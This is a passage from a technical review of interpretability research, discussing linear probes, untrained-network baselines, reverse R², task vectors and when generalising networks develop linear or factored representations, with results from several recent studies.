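Arithmetic is a clearer case because we know exactly how the answer depends on the input. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) trained transformers to read the digits of a number n and write the digits of the next number in its Collatz sequence. The next number is n/2 if n is even and 3n + 1 if n is odd. In base 8, the remainder of n after division by 8 is the last digit of n. The first digit of the answer is harder to compute because it can depend on carries from every position. For example, in base 8, 251 becomes 774, but 253 becomes 1002.

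Gomezjurado Gonzalez fitted the same linear classifier to the raw digits, an encoder with random weights, and a trained encoder at two stages. The model began to generalise near step 44,000.

| What the classifier reads | Remainder after division by 16 | First digit of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input digits | 1.000 | 0.607 |
| Random encoder | 1.000 | 0.852 |
| Trained encoder, step 2,000 | 1.000 | 0.939 |
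| Trained encoder, step 160,000 | 1.000 | 0.995 |

The perfect score for the remainder is not evidence of learning, because a probe on the raw digits also scores perfectly. Training did improve the score for the first digit of the answer, but only to 0.939, compared with 0.852 for a random encoder. The model also reached this score long before it generalised.

The language model Pythia-160M shows the same pattern. When its weights were random, classifiers recovered the remainders after division by 2, 4 and 8 with 100% accuracy, and two harder remainders, which depend on the last two digits, with 73% to 94% accuracy. A probe can also find part of an answer that the model cannot produce. After ordinary language training but before fine-tuning, the larger Pythia-1.4B gave no correct answers to the Collatz problem, yet a linear classifier recovered the answer's remainder after division by 8 perfectly.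 Gomezjurado Gonzalez did not test the larger model with random weights.

Random features can support even the full computation if there is enough training data. Gomezjurado Gonzalez trained a new decoder on a frozen encoder. With 50,000 training numbers, the decoder reached over 99% accuracy on a random encoder. With 1,000, it reached 96% on a trained encoder and 27% on a random one. Part of the benefit of training the encoder was therefore that a decoder could learn to use its features from few examples. A probe score computed from plenty of labelled data can fail to show this advantage.

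Lampinen and McClelland did not run this regression on their polynomial network, but it would need the same baselines. Their encoder receives the polynomial's values at 50 points, so it may preserve a lot of information about the constant term even with random weights. A high R² for that coefficient would mean little unless it clearly exceeded the R² for an untrained copy of the encoder.

### Why random features are enough

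A linear probe can succeed on an untrained network because, with enough random features, almost any sufficiently smooth target becomes linearly decodable. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt show this in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), using a classical result about random features.

Let each random feature be a function ψ(x; ω) of the input x, where ω stands for its randomly chosen weights, and let its size never exceed K. Suppose that the target z is a weighted average over all the features we might have drawn:

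z(x) = E[β(ω)ψ(x; ω)],

where the average of β(ω)² is at most R². Smooth targets have such a formula with a fairly small R. The argument then has three steps.

1. Draw d features and combine them linearly as ẑ(x) = (1/d) Σᵢ β(ωᵢ)ψ(x; ωᵢ). This is an ordinary sample mean, and each of its terms has the expected value z(x).
2. The mean squared error of a sample mean shrinks in proportion to 1/d. Here it is at most K²R²/d, or kK²R²/d in total for k targets.
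3. A quantity that cannot be negative is rarely much larger than its average (Markov's inequality). So if d is at least kK²R²/(εδ), the total squared error is at most ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

No step involves training. A wide enough random network will pass the probing test for any target that meets the condition. The result guarantees only that a good linear readout exists, not that a researcher can find it from a small sample.

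Some properties are still harder to decode than others because their R is larger. Suppose there are 32 binary inputs, each coded as 1 or −1, and random features that favour no input over another and never exceed 1 in size. For a target equal to one of the inputs, R² is at least 32. For the parity of four inputs, R² is at least 35,960, because there are 35,960 groups of four inputs and the features favour none of them. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the formula gives at least 3,200 features in the first case and about 3.6 million in the second. Fewer may be enough, but the contrast fits the experiments, in which easy properties could be decoded from untrained networks while hard ones stayed near chance.

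### Reverse R², spectral concentration and transfer

Kutluozen and colleagues distinguish linear decodability from a much stronger property, which they call a *linear world model*. Let z̃ be the factors of interest, rescaled so that each has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. A representation r is a linear world model of these factors if

r = Wz̃ + μ + e,

where μ is a constant vector and the remainder e is uncorrelated with the factors and small compared with Wz̃. Linear decodability requires only that the factors be linear functions of r. Here r must itself be nearly a linear function of the factors, which leaves little room for curvature or unrelated information. They propose three tests of whether a representation comes close to this.

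*Reverse R²* is the share of a representation's variance explained by all the factors together, so it extends the measure that Lampinen and colleagues used for single features. Suppose a representation has 100 coordinates with equal variance, of which two are independent factors and the other 98 are unrelated to them. A probe recovers the factors perfectly, but reverse R² is 0.02. Linear functions of k independent factors span at most k dimensions, so reverse R² cannot exceed the share of variance in the first k principal components. The researchers therefore also report it as a fraction of this ceiling.

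*Spectral concentration* measures whether the leading components follow the factors, regardless of how much variance those components have. It is the reverse R² of the first k components after each is rescaled to a variance of 1. This equals the share of a component's variance that a linear function of the factors explains, averaged across the k components.

In a *transfer test*, researchers fit a probe under one condition and apply it under another. The new condition might be a different drawing style, or factor values outside the range used to fit the probe. If the probe relied on a pattern found only in the first condition, it should fail in the second.

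Low scores on these tests are evidence against a representation being a linear world model, but high scores do not prove that it is one. We also can't tell from low scores why a representation falls short. A low reverse R² may mean that the representation holds a lot of other information, or that it encodes the factors along a curve. For the artificial arc r = (cos c, sin c, 0.01c), a linear probe recovers c perfectly, but the reverse R² is about 0.83, even though r contains no information except c. On the 342° arc of multiplication tasks, the forward R² is 0.69 and the reverse R² is 0.37.

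### A simulation with known factors

To check the tests, Kutluozen and colleagues built a simulation with two factors, each drawn at random between −1 and 1. A fixed set of 256 random cosine functions turned the factors into inputs, and a small nonlinear network turned the inputs into a representation. They left some networks untrained and trained others to output the two factors through a linear readout, in some cases with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

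| Network, 1,024 features wide | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration | Forward R² outside the fitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.78 | close to 1 | 0.996 |
| Untrained | 1.000 | about 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.892 |

An ordinary probe cannot distinguish these networks, and the untrained ones already had a forward R² of about 1 at a width of around 100. Reverse R² separates them clearly. The other two tests separate them less well at this width, though both showed larger gaps in narrower networks.

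The researchers attribute the effect of weight decay to scale. If a factor lies along a direction with scale s, the readout needs a weight of 1/s to recover it. Weight decay penalizes the square of this weight, 1/s², which favors a larger scale. Without the penalty, the network can leave the factor at a small scale without losing accuracy. Two networks trained on the same task can therefore be equally accurate but differ considerably in reverse R² because of a routine training setting.

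### Pretrained vision models

Kutluozen and colleagues then applied the tests to image models. They generated simple scenes of four people and two animals, each drawn in two styles, and used the figures' 12 position coordinates as the factors. They also used three standard single-object image datasets (dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D) and photographs of faces from CelebA, labelled with 40 attributes. The table gives results for DINOv3-B/16, a model trained on images without labels, and for the same architecture with random weights.

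| Images | Forward R², pretrained | Forward R², random | Reverse R², pretrained | Reverse R², random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn scenes | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Face photographs | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| dSprites | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| MPI3D | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.40 |

On the drawn scenes, pretraining raised reverse R² about eightfold, but only to about a third of the ceiling. Spectral concentration rose from 0.03 to 0.26. All six pretrained transformers tested on these scenes scored higher on both measures than their random versions. The positions therefore make up a noticeable but modest part of what the models represent. Among three sizes of DINOv3, the largest had a higher forward R² than the smallest (0.91 against 0.86) but a lower reverse R² (0.17 against 0.26). So positions can be decoded more accurately even when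 they account for a smaller share of the variance, perhaps because a larger model represents more things besides these positions.

A high reverse R² can mislead, as it does on the single-object collections, where the random networks scored much higher than the pretrained ones. Position, size and colour account for much of the pixel variation in these images, so a network whose activations stay close to its input will score well without having learned anything. The raw pixels of 3D Shapes had a reverse R² of 0.84.

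Reverse R² also depends on how the researcher codes the factors. On 3D Shapes, the pretrained model scored 0.56 below the random one when angles were coded by their sine and cosine, but 0.08 above it when every factor was coded as a simple index. The same problem would arise with tasks. Describing a quadratic by its values at three points instead of its coefficients would not change reverse R², because the values and coefficients are linear functions of each other, but describing it by its roots could change the score a lot.

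The transfer test gave mixed results. When the researchers fitted a probe to one drawing style and applied it to the other, its predictions for DINOv3-B/16 had an average correlation of 0.46 with the true positions, compared with 0.10 for the same model with random weights. For CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, the figures were 0.34 and 0.31. A ResNet-50 with random weights transferred better than the pretrained one. Transfer results therefore need to be compared with an untrained baseline, just as ordinary probing results do.

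### Computing a feature and giving it variance

Reverse R² and variance explained measure the same quantity, so we can compare the experiments directly. The hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' trained network scored about 0.05, while the untrained network in the simulation scored about 0.2 for factors it had never learned. A researcher who used reverse R² to measure learning would rank these two cases in the wrong order. No threshold could separate learned from unlearned features, because the easy feature in the same trained network scored over 0.5, so learned features fall both above and below the untrained network's score.

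Kutluozen and colleagues tested whether a chosen set of factors dominates the variation in a representation. They found that high linear decodability does not imply dominance, and that the chosen factors fell well short of dominance in the pretrained models they tested. The earlier experiments addressed a different question and showed that a network can compute a feature perfectly without giving it much variance. The hard feature was also linearly decodable in the last hidden layer, since the output layer that predicted it was a linear classifier. The network had therefore learned the feature, even though it was not a linear world model of it.

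Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests undervalue factors with little variance, and they don't treat dominance as something a good model should have. But they expect directions from representations that fail the tests to be less reliable for steering when the inputs change. Neither set of experiments settles whether they are right. The hard feature worked on every held-out input despite its small share of the variance, but those inputs came from the same distribution as the training data.

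Comparing probe accuracy on a trained network with accuracy on an untrained one comes closer to testing what the network learned. In networks with random weights, probes decode features like the hard feature at close to chance, so high accuracy after training is an improvement. But probes can already decode the last digit of a number in base 8 perfectly before training, which leaves no room for improvement. An improvement over the untrained baseline shows that training made a property easier to decode, whatever its share of the variance.

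A feature's share of the variance in a representation can still influence how much later training relies on that feature, even if the original network computed every feature without error. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the representations of their finished networks, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one.

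The two regressions could likewise give opposite impressions of the same parameter in a task representation. Suppose the coefficient of x² in the polynomial network had a forward R² far above that of an untrained encoder but a reverse R² of only 0.01. We could conclude that training had made the coefficient linearly available and that a plot of the leading components would probably not show it. Because neither regression involves the reader F, we could not conclude that the network neglects the coefficient or that it relies on the direction the probe found.

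## Does generalising across tasks produce linear structure after all?

The case against a linear layout has so far rested on an argument about which networks are possible, and on one polynomial network whose coefficients nobody tried to decode. But experiments comparing networks that generalise with those that don't mostly favour a linear layout. In several of them, linear structure grows as generalisation improves, and a 2026 theorem implies that it must under certain conditions.

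### Tasks assembled from modules

The most direct evidence comes from Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. Each of their tasks combines up to K of M modules, where module k is a weight matrix Θₖ. The task is

f(x) = Ω ReLU(Σₖ zₖΘₖx),

where Ω is an output matrix that all tasks share, and zₖ is the strength of module k (0 if the task doesn't use it, otherwise between 0.5 and 1). The list z holds the task parameters. There are 560 ways to choose three modules out of 16, and with six possible strengths for each module this gives more than 120,000 tasks. A hypernetwork generates the tasks, but the network that has to learn them is an ordinary multilayer perceptron. It receives x concatenated with a code for the task.

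Redhardt and colleagues tried six codes. Three are linear in z: z itself, a fixed random rotation of z, and an instruction that names the modules in words. The other three are nonlinear: the output of an invertible neural network applied to z, a scrambling function called the interval shuffle, and a set of example inputs and outputs. After training, the researchers fitted linear probes for z to both the code and the network's third hidden layer. The table gives results for M = 16 and K = 3, and its last two columns are for tasks held out of training.

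| Task code | Linear probe on the code (R²) | Linear probe on third hidden layer (R²) | Network's answers (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| z itself | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Rotation | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Instruction | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Invertible network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Interval shuffle | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Examples | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

(A negative R² means that the probe does worse than guessing the mean.)

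All six versions generalised well, and in all six the task parameters were linearly decodable from the third layer, even when they were far from linearly decodable in the code. Redhardt and colleagues infer that the networks convert the task into a linear form internally. They found the same pattern in a second family of tasks, where a network has to act well in a grid world whose rewards combine several preferences.

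Generalisation improved with the number of training tasks and the size of the network. The number of training tasks needed for an R² above 0.95 grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. One reason is that a general solution needs fewer neurons than memorisation. Redhardt and colleagues prove that a perceptron can approximate the whole family of tasks with a number of neurons proportional to M, while the number needed to memorise every task grows exponentially.

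Generalisation also depended on which modules appeared in training and how they were combined. The network cannot learn a module that never appears. Generalisation suffered when the modules split into groups that never appeared together, for instance if modules 1 to 8 combined only with each other. Two task families can then match on every training task but differ on tasks that mix the groups, so the training data cannot determine which is right. Including a few very rare modules also hurt generalisation, although including a few very common ones did not.

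### What decodability in a later layer establishes

Comparing networks that generalised with those that failed gives stronger evidence than high probe scores alone because, as Kutluozen and colleagues argue, a wide layer of random features can also make parameters decodable. When Redhardt and colleagues varied the share of tasks held out of training, a straight-line fit to the probe score accounted for at least 94% of the variation in how well networks generalised. When they varied network size within each code, it accounted for 84–93%.

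The networks that received z itself started with a perfectly linear task code, but in those that failed to generalise, the deeper layers lost the information. A linear task code is therefore not enough for generalisation.

Linear structure isn't necessary either, if we take the code to be the task representation r and the perceptron to be the reader. The invertible-network code is a practical version of the curved map g in the reparameterisation argument, and training found a reader that can use it, though R² was 0.05 lower. Some of the nonlinear codes needed a larger network, which fits the point that undoing g uses up part of the reader's capacity. If we instead treat the third layer's activations as the representation, the same network is linearly organised. This illustrates why Lee and colleagues want every claim about linearity to name a location. The third layer also receives x, so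 its activations represent the task mixed with one particular input.

Redhardt and colleagues prove that a decoder exists for any network that generalises, but the decoder need not be linear. If a network answers correctly on more than a fraction 1 − δ of all pairs of task and input, and no two tasks agree on a fraction 1 − 2√δ or more of the inputs, then some function recovers z from the code for at least a fraction 1 − √δ of the tasks. With δ = 0.01, for example, the function works for at least 90% of tasks if the network is right on more than 99% of these pairs and no two tasks agree on 80% or more of the inputs.

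If the network is wrong on at most δ of the pairs, then for all but √δ of the tasks it is wrong on fewer than √δ of the inputs. If two such tasks shared a code, the network would give the same answers for both, so the tasks would agree on more than 1 − 2√δ of the inputs, which the second condition rules out. The decoder can therefore run the network on every input and look up which task its answers match. This decoder is highly nonlinear. The theorem establishes that the code identifies the task, but the evidence that it does so linearly is experimental.

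Image generators show a weaker version of the same correlation. Redhardt and colleagues gave four of them prompts that combine familiar concepts in odd ways, such as a panda that wears a Hawaiian shirt and has melons for eyes. The models more often drew the prompts correctly in families whose concepts were easier to decode from the activations. Decodability accounted for 49–76% of the variation in success, depending on the model.

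They conclude that nonlinear representations are possible in principle but that successful generalisation "depends on linear representations of compositional structure". The experiments support a close association between linear representation and generalisation in later layers, but they don't show that the linear form causes the success, because none of them changed the form of a layer's representation while holding everything else fixed. A network that computes the right answer may end up with decodable parameters near its output as a result.

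### Coverage and additive features

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) controlled coverage more tightly, though for image features rather than tasks. They took two concepts with n values each, such as colour and shape, and trained a ResNet-50 on only k combinations for each value. The network had a separate linear output layer for each concept, and they tested whether it could identify both values in combinations it had never seen.

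With three values and two combinations per value, accuracy was close to 100% on the training combinations but fell sharply on new combinations for some concepts. In one dataset, digit recognition accuracy fell by about 78%. In a similar setting with one combination per value, accuracy still dropped by 60–80% when the network was trained on four times as many images of the same combinations. Training on more combinations did improve accuracy on new ones.

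Uselis and colleagues then measured how the representations changed with coverage. They averaged the representations of all images that share a value, which gives one vector for "red", one for "square" and so on, and asked how much of the variance the sums of these vectors explain. If a red square's representation is always close to "red" plus "square", the representation is *linearly factored*. They found three phases:

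- With up to 10% of the combinations, probes decoded the concepts with less than 80% accuracy, and performance on new combinations was at chance.
- With 25–75%, probes reached 100%, but the representations were only beginning to factor, and accuracy on new combinations was 60–80%.
- Above 75%, the sums explained more than 80% of the variance, and accuracy on new combinations passed 90% in most datasets.

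In the middle phase, a linear probe could decode both concepts perfectly, but the network's own output layer still failed on many new combinations. The probe had an advantage because it was trained on examples of every combination, while the output layer was trained on only some of them.

Linear factoring removes the need for those extra examples. Suppose the network has seen a red square, a red circle and a blue circle. If the representation is factored, then

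blue square = blue circle + red square − red circle.

A linear classifier's scores satisfy the same equation. If its score for "blue" is 1 on blue things and 0 on the rest, its score on the unseen blue square must be 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Uselis and colleagues generalise this in a proposition. If the representation is linearly factored and the vectors for the 2n values span 2n − 1 dimensions, two combinations per value are enough to learn a linear classifier that gets all the other combinations right.

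The calculation links combinations through the values they share, so the training combinations must form a connected chain, as they do in the diagonal pattern that Uselis and colleagues used. If red and blue appeared only with squares and circles, and green and yellow only with triangles and stars, the calculation would not work for a green square. Redhardt and colleagues found the same connectedness requirement for modules.

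By the proposition, factoring is enough for easy generalisation with a linear classifier. In the experiments, factoring and generalisation increased together. Pretrained models such as CLIP and DINOv2 were partly factored. When Uselis and colleagues estimated these models' value vectors from two combinations per value, accuracy on new combinations exceeded 90% for some concepts but was far lower for others.

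Networks that encode information compositionally can still generalise poorly. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) finds consistent evidence of compositional encoding, but points to earlier work in which a network trained on "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made errors when it was the object. One explanation in the paper is that networks build compositional representations only for the combinations they have encountered. If so, a researcher who measures structure on familiar combinations would overestimate how far it extends.

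### An argument that linearity is necessary

The strongest theoretical claim is in a later work by the same three researchers, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. They fix an encoder, train a linear classifier on a subset of the combinations of k yes-or-no concepts, and require three things:

1. *Divisibility*: the classifier can assign every combination of concept values to some point in the space.
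2. *Transferability*: whichever permitted subset it trained on, the classifier is right about every combination.
3. *Stability*: classifiers trained on different permitted subsets assign the same probabilities to every input.

The permitted subsets are either all those with just over half of the combinations, or all those made up of one combination plus the k others that differ from it in a single concept. Under these conditions, with gradient descent on the usual cross-entropy loss, the representation must be linearly factored. Changing one concept must also move the representation in a direction perpendicular to the direction for every other concept. With two concepts, the four representations form a rectangle.

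The proof uses the known result that gradient descent on separable data approaches the classifier with the widest margin between the classes. Stability then forces every training point to lie on the edge of that margin. Changing one concept therefore cannot alter the classifier's output for another, and each such change adds a fixed vector to the representation.

Without stability, classifying unseen combinations correctly doesn't guarantee linear factoring. For example, the four combinations of two concepts could lie at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1.2, 1.2). These points don't form a rectangle, and they are not linearly factored, because factoring would put the last one at (1, 1). Yet if we train a widest-margin classifier for either concept on any three of the points, it classifies the fourth correctly. Only the stability condition fails, because the boundary depends on which point we leave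 out. For the first concept, leaving out (1.2, 1.2) gives a vertical boundary halfway between 0 and 1, while leaving out (0, 0) gives a tilted one.

A representation can therefore support correct answers on every unseen combination without being exactly linear, even with a linear readout. Exact linearity becomes necessary when we also require that retraining on different data never change a probability. Uselis and colleagues call this stability requirement an idealisation and suggest relaxing it. They also note that real encoders are trained once on one dataset, whereas the theorem considers many classifiers on a fixed encoder.

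Pretrained models only partly have the linear structure the theorem predicts. Across CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models, sums of value vectors explained 40–60% of the variance in the directions that linear probes for the concepts use, compared with 12–42% for models with random weights. Directions for different concepts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in a random model. Models in which the sums explained more of the variance also did better on unseen combinations, so the theorem may describe a limit that models approach.

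The theorem applies to representations that a linear classifier reads. If a network has a nonlinear head, Uselis and colleagues treat every layer before the final linear one as part of the encoder. This is legitimate, but the theorem then covers only the representation that the final layer reads, and not a task vector that passes through further nonlinear layers.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) makes the related prediction that transformers should represent each conditionally independent factor behind the data in its own subspace, perpendicular to the others. The representation within each subspace could still be considerably curved. For example, one factor could trace an arc in one plane while another traces a spiral in a perpendicular plane.

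### Many tasks at once

Linear structure can also arise from the number of tasks a network performs. In *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) consider a network that receives t noisy observations of a hidden point x\* with D coordinates and has to answer many yes-or-no questions of the form "is cᵢ·x\* greater than bᵢ?". They prove that if the network gives the correct probability for every question, its internal state must contain the best estimate μ of x\*.

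The probability reveals a distance. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the correct probability of "yes" is

Pᵢ = Φ(√t(cᵢ·μ − bᵢ)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Inverting Φ gives cᵢ·μ − bᵢ. With σ = 0.2 and t = 4, for example, a probability of 0.84 means that the estimate lies about 0.1 beyond the boundary, if cᵢ has length 1. Each question supplies one linear equation in μ, so D independent questions are enough to solve for it.

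At this stage, μ can be recovered from the internal state Z, but not necessarily linearly. Linearity comes from the output layer, which computes each probability as a sigmoid of a weighted sum of Z. The sigmoid and Φ have nearly the same shape, so inverting one almost cancels the other, and cᵢ·μ − bᵢ is approximately proportional to the weighted sum. The theorem thus assumes a linear readout followed by a sigmoid. It also requires noise, because without noise the correct probabilities are all 0 or 1 and carry no information about distance.

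Experiments support this. In recurrent networks with two hidden coordinates, Vafidis and colleagues fitted a linear decoder to three quadrants of the plane and tested it on the fourth. The median R² was 0.96, compared with 0.97 when they fitted it to all four. Performance was poor with fewer questions than coordinates and improved once there were at least as many. Transformers already performed well when the two numbers were equal.

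This is good evidence that many demands on one representation can make it linear, but "task" means something different here. The network answers all the questions at once, so it needs no vector to select one, and the quantity that becomes linear is a property of the input. Vafidis and colleagues stress that the demands must apply simultaneously, and say this is why networks that perform one task at a time, according to context, typically do not develop such representations. Networks with a task vector are in this group.

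In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained transformers on different numbers of tasks. The tasks were seven kinds of geometric question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The models were given arbitrary city codes, never the coordinates. Six of the seven kinds could be learned to high accuracy alone, but models trained on a single kind represented the cities in very different arrangements, from threads to scattered clusters. Training on two or three kinds made the arrangements much more alike, even between models that had no kind of question in common. In a model trained on all seven, the first two principal components resembled a map of the world.

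Training on more tasks therefore made the layout more regular and easier to see with linear tools, but models didn't need that layout to do well on one task. The layout also didn't guarantee generalisation. When Park taught the seven-task model about 100 invented cities using only distance questions, the model could not use what it learned to answer other kinds of question. When Park used angle questions about the same cities instead, the learning carried over to every kind. As in the experiments of Vafidis and colleagues, the layout represents the inputs, and Park did not examine how the models represent which question they are answering.

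### Task vectors as mixtures of beliefs

The work closest to task representations is *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, in which Yan, Yang and Zhong trained small transformers from scratch. In one setting, each task is a loaded die with its own probabilities, and the model predicts the next roll from the previous ones. In the others, the tasks are linear regressions and Markov chains (sequences in which each token's probabilities depend only on the previous token).

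They define the task vector θₖ as the difference between the average hidden state on task k and the average over all tasks, in the limit of a long context. After enough rolls, the hidden state at position t is approximately

hₜ ≈ μₜ + θₖ + ν(sₜ),

where μₜ is the overall mean at that position and ν(sₜ) is a vector for the current token sₜ. In a short context, the model cannot yet know the task, and a weighted average of task vectors takes the place of θₖ:

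hₜ ≈ μₜ + Σₖ βₖθₖ + ν(sₜ).

The weights βₖ are non-negative and add up to 1. Yan and colleagues found that they closely track the Bayesian posterior, the probability of each task given the sequence so far. Suppose the model has learned two dice and starts with equal weights on them. Die A shows a six half of the time, and die B is fair. One six triples the odds in favour of A, so the weights move from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.75, 0.25). A second six moves them to (0.9, 0.1). With each six, the hidden state moves along the line from θ_B towards θ_A.

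Interventions confirmed that the model uses these weights. When the researchers replaced them with random ones, the model's predictions moved towards those for the corresponding mixture of tasks. For Markov chains, the divergence from the intended predictions fell from 0.23 to 0.06. It stayed between 0.14 and 0.20 when they used the same plane but assigned its corners to the wrong tasks. The additive description holds best in the middle layers. In the last layer of the Markov model, about half the variance between conditions came from interactions between task and token, which the formula leaves out.

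This is causal evidence for linear structure in the activations that specify the task, which is more than the other studies provide. It is less informative about how the network arranges a *family* of tasks, because these models learned only three. An affine map can send any three points that are not on one line to any three sets of task parameters, so a linear probe would fit the tasks perfectly under any such arrangement.

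### New tasks in other directions

Three task vectors are also too few to represent new tasks. A six-sided die has five free probabilities, but the triangle has only two dimensions, so a model that kept its representation within that plane could not smoothly distinguish all possible dice. Yan and colleagues prove a lower bound on how far the representation must leave the task-vector subspace when the new tasks vary in many more ways than the subspace has dimensions.

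To test this, Yan and colleagues trained models on three common tasks, which supplied 90% of the sequences, and a varying number of rare tasks, which shared the other 10%. With few rare tasks, the models treated a new task as a mixture of the tasks they had already learned. With many, they estimated new tasks from the context, and their hidden states on new tasks became nearly perpendicular to the plane of the common task vectors. The change came from how little data each rare task had. It did not occur over the range tested when the amount of data per rare task stayed the same as the number of rare tasks grew. Making the model wider only delayed the change.

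Two random subspaces in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so the angle alone is weak evidence. Yan and colleagues therefore suppressed each subspace in turn. The table shows the percentage of the benefit from context that the model lost each time.

| Training data | Suppressed directions | Loss on common tasks | Loss on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | Task vectors | 211% | 12% |
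| Dice | Perpendicular subspace | 4% | 96% |
| Regressions | Task vectors | 84% | −1% |
| Regressions | Perpendicular subspace | 3% | 85% |
| Markov chains | Task vectors | 132% | 13% |
| Markov chains | Perpendicular subspace | 2% | 100% |

Suppressing random directions instead reduced performance by only 2–3%. A probe or a set of average vectors fitted to the common tasks would therefore mostly miss the directions that the model uses for new tasks, and could make it look as if the model doesn't represent those tasks.

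The same experiment also provides some of the best evidence *for* linear organisation. The perpendicular subspace linearly encodes the statistics of the context, which for dice are the frequencies of each face so far. These frequencies estimate the die's probabilities and hence its task parameters. A model that generalises to new dice therefore represents them approximately linearly, although the theorem doesn't require this.

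Yan and colleagues found a similar pattern in 12 pretrained language models on word tasks that Todd and colleagues had used to study function vectors. As the number of examples grew, the hidden states for ordinary tasks moved towards the matching task vector. The hidden states for unnatural variants, which altered the input word or the answer, stayed almost perpendicular to the task vectors in all but one model. Yan and colleagues did not intervene in these models, so the result is only observational.

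### Bracket strings without a task vector

The additive description fails for a fourth kind of data, in which each task is one of the 16,796 balanced strings of 20 brackets ("(()())" is a balanced string of 6). To make a sequence, Yan and colleagues place the string's brackets in order at random positions among unrelated tokens.

With a die, the task and the current token are enough to predict the next roll, so the hidden state can converge to a sum of two vectors. With brackets, the model also has to track how far the string has progressed. At positions where a bracket must match one far back, almost all the variance in the hidden state remained after fixing the string and its last three planted brackets, so the hidden state there depends on more than these.

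The model had reached near-optimal loss by tracking the entire sequence of brackets so far. That sequence explained about 97% of the variance, while a running count of unclosed brackets left 58–84% unexplained. Averaging the hidden states for one string therefore mixes many different stages, and the average may not resemble the state at any of them. The description still held for Markov chains that depend on the last ten tokens, so memory alone does not cause the failure. The description fails when no fixed number of recent tokens is enough to predict the next one.

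This problem is different from curvature or equivalent representations. A researcher could still compute an average for each string and call it a task vector, but the average would not have the meaning the method assumes.

### Straight paths within a prompt

Large language models can also show linear structure in one kind of prompt but not another. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed the hidden states of Gemma 2 from token to token and measured the angle between successive steps. The angle is 0° if three states lie on a straight line in order, and larger if the path bends. A path *straightens* if its average angle is smaller in a later layer than in the first.

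In one test, the model read a random walk on a hidden 6 × 6 grid with a common word at each point. With a longer context, it got better at predicting which words were neighbours, and the path through its middle layers became straighter. Across five context lengths, straightening correlated at 0.99 with the scores the model gave to valid next words. The effect persisted in a second kind of grid for steps the context had never shown, so the model was not just repeating sequences.

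Few-shot prompts gave a different result. When the model learned to name capitals from examples, the path straightened over the fixed formatting between question and answer, but not over the answer itself. On riddles, the answer's path was less straight with eight examples than with none. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models use different mechanisms for different kinds of context.

The few-shot tasks included ones from the work on function vectors, so a model can have a usable task vector without any straightening in its answers. The path of one prompt's tokens is also separate from the layout of many tasks, so tasks could lie along a line while every prompt follows a winding path, or the reverse. These measurements therefore don't show whether tasks are linearly organised or, since they involved no interventions, whether straight paths help the model predict.

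### Conflicts with the polynomial network

Most of the apparent conflict with the polynomial network comes from comparing different places in a network. The theorems of Uselis and colleagues and of Vafidis and colleagues assume a linear readout. The polynomial network's readout of r is nonlinear, so neither theorem constrains r. The layers that Redhardt and colleagues probed also come after some nonlinear processing of the task code. Their nearest equivalent would be the hypernetwork's hidden layers, where the coefficients could be linearly decodable whatever the shape of r.

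Linear factoring also allows constants to lie on an arc. It requires the contributions of different concepts to add, but the vectors for one concept's values can lie anywhere. If each coefficient of a polynomial is a concept, the vectors for the constant term could follow an arc, as long as changing the constant term had the same effect on r whatever the other coefficients were.

There does seem to be a real disagreement here. In Lampinen and McClelland's plots, adding 3 roughly rotated the whole arrangement. A rotation by an angle α about the middle moves a point at distance d from the middle by 2d sin(α/2), so a complex polynomial near the middle moves less than a constant on the edge. Under linear factoring, going from 2 to 5 would move r by the same vector as going from 2 + x² to 5 + x². The full vectors might still come closer to factoring than the two plotted dimensions suggest. Comparing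 those two displacements in the full space would show whether they do, at least for the constant term.

The other disagreement is over what probe scores to expect. In the experiments of Redhardt and colleagues, networks whose later layers had low probe scores generalised badly, so a low score is a reasonable warning sign for networks of that kind. The polynomial network generalised well, so if it follows the same pattern, its coefficients should be linearly decodable at some stage between r and the output. If they were not, it would be the first known exception among networks that generalise across a whole family of tasks. But the same experiments give no reason to expect a high score at r itself, because three of the six task codes were nonlinear and the networks that received them still generalised.

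## Probes that allow some nonlinearity

A linear probe can miss task parameters that r determines exactly. In the four-vector example it scores zero, while a probe that can use the product r₁r₂ recovers everything. A more flexible probe can fix this, but it may compute the answer itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if a representation loses no information, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any labelling of it.

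The decoder in Redhardt and colleagues' proof is an extreme case. It runs the network and looks up which task the network's answers match. It would recover the task parameters from any layout, even an encrypted one, so we could learn nothing about the layout from its success.

### Composition and geometry in molecules

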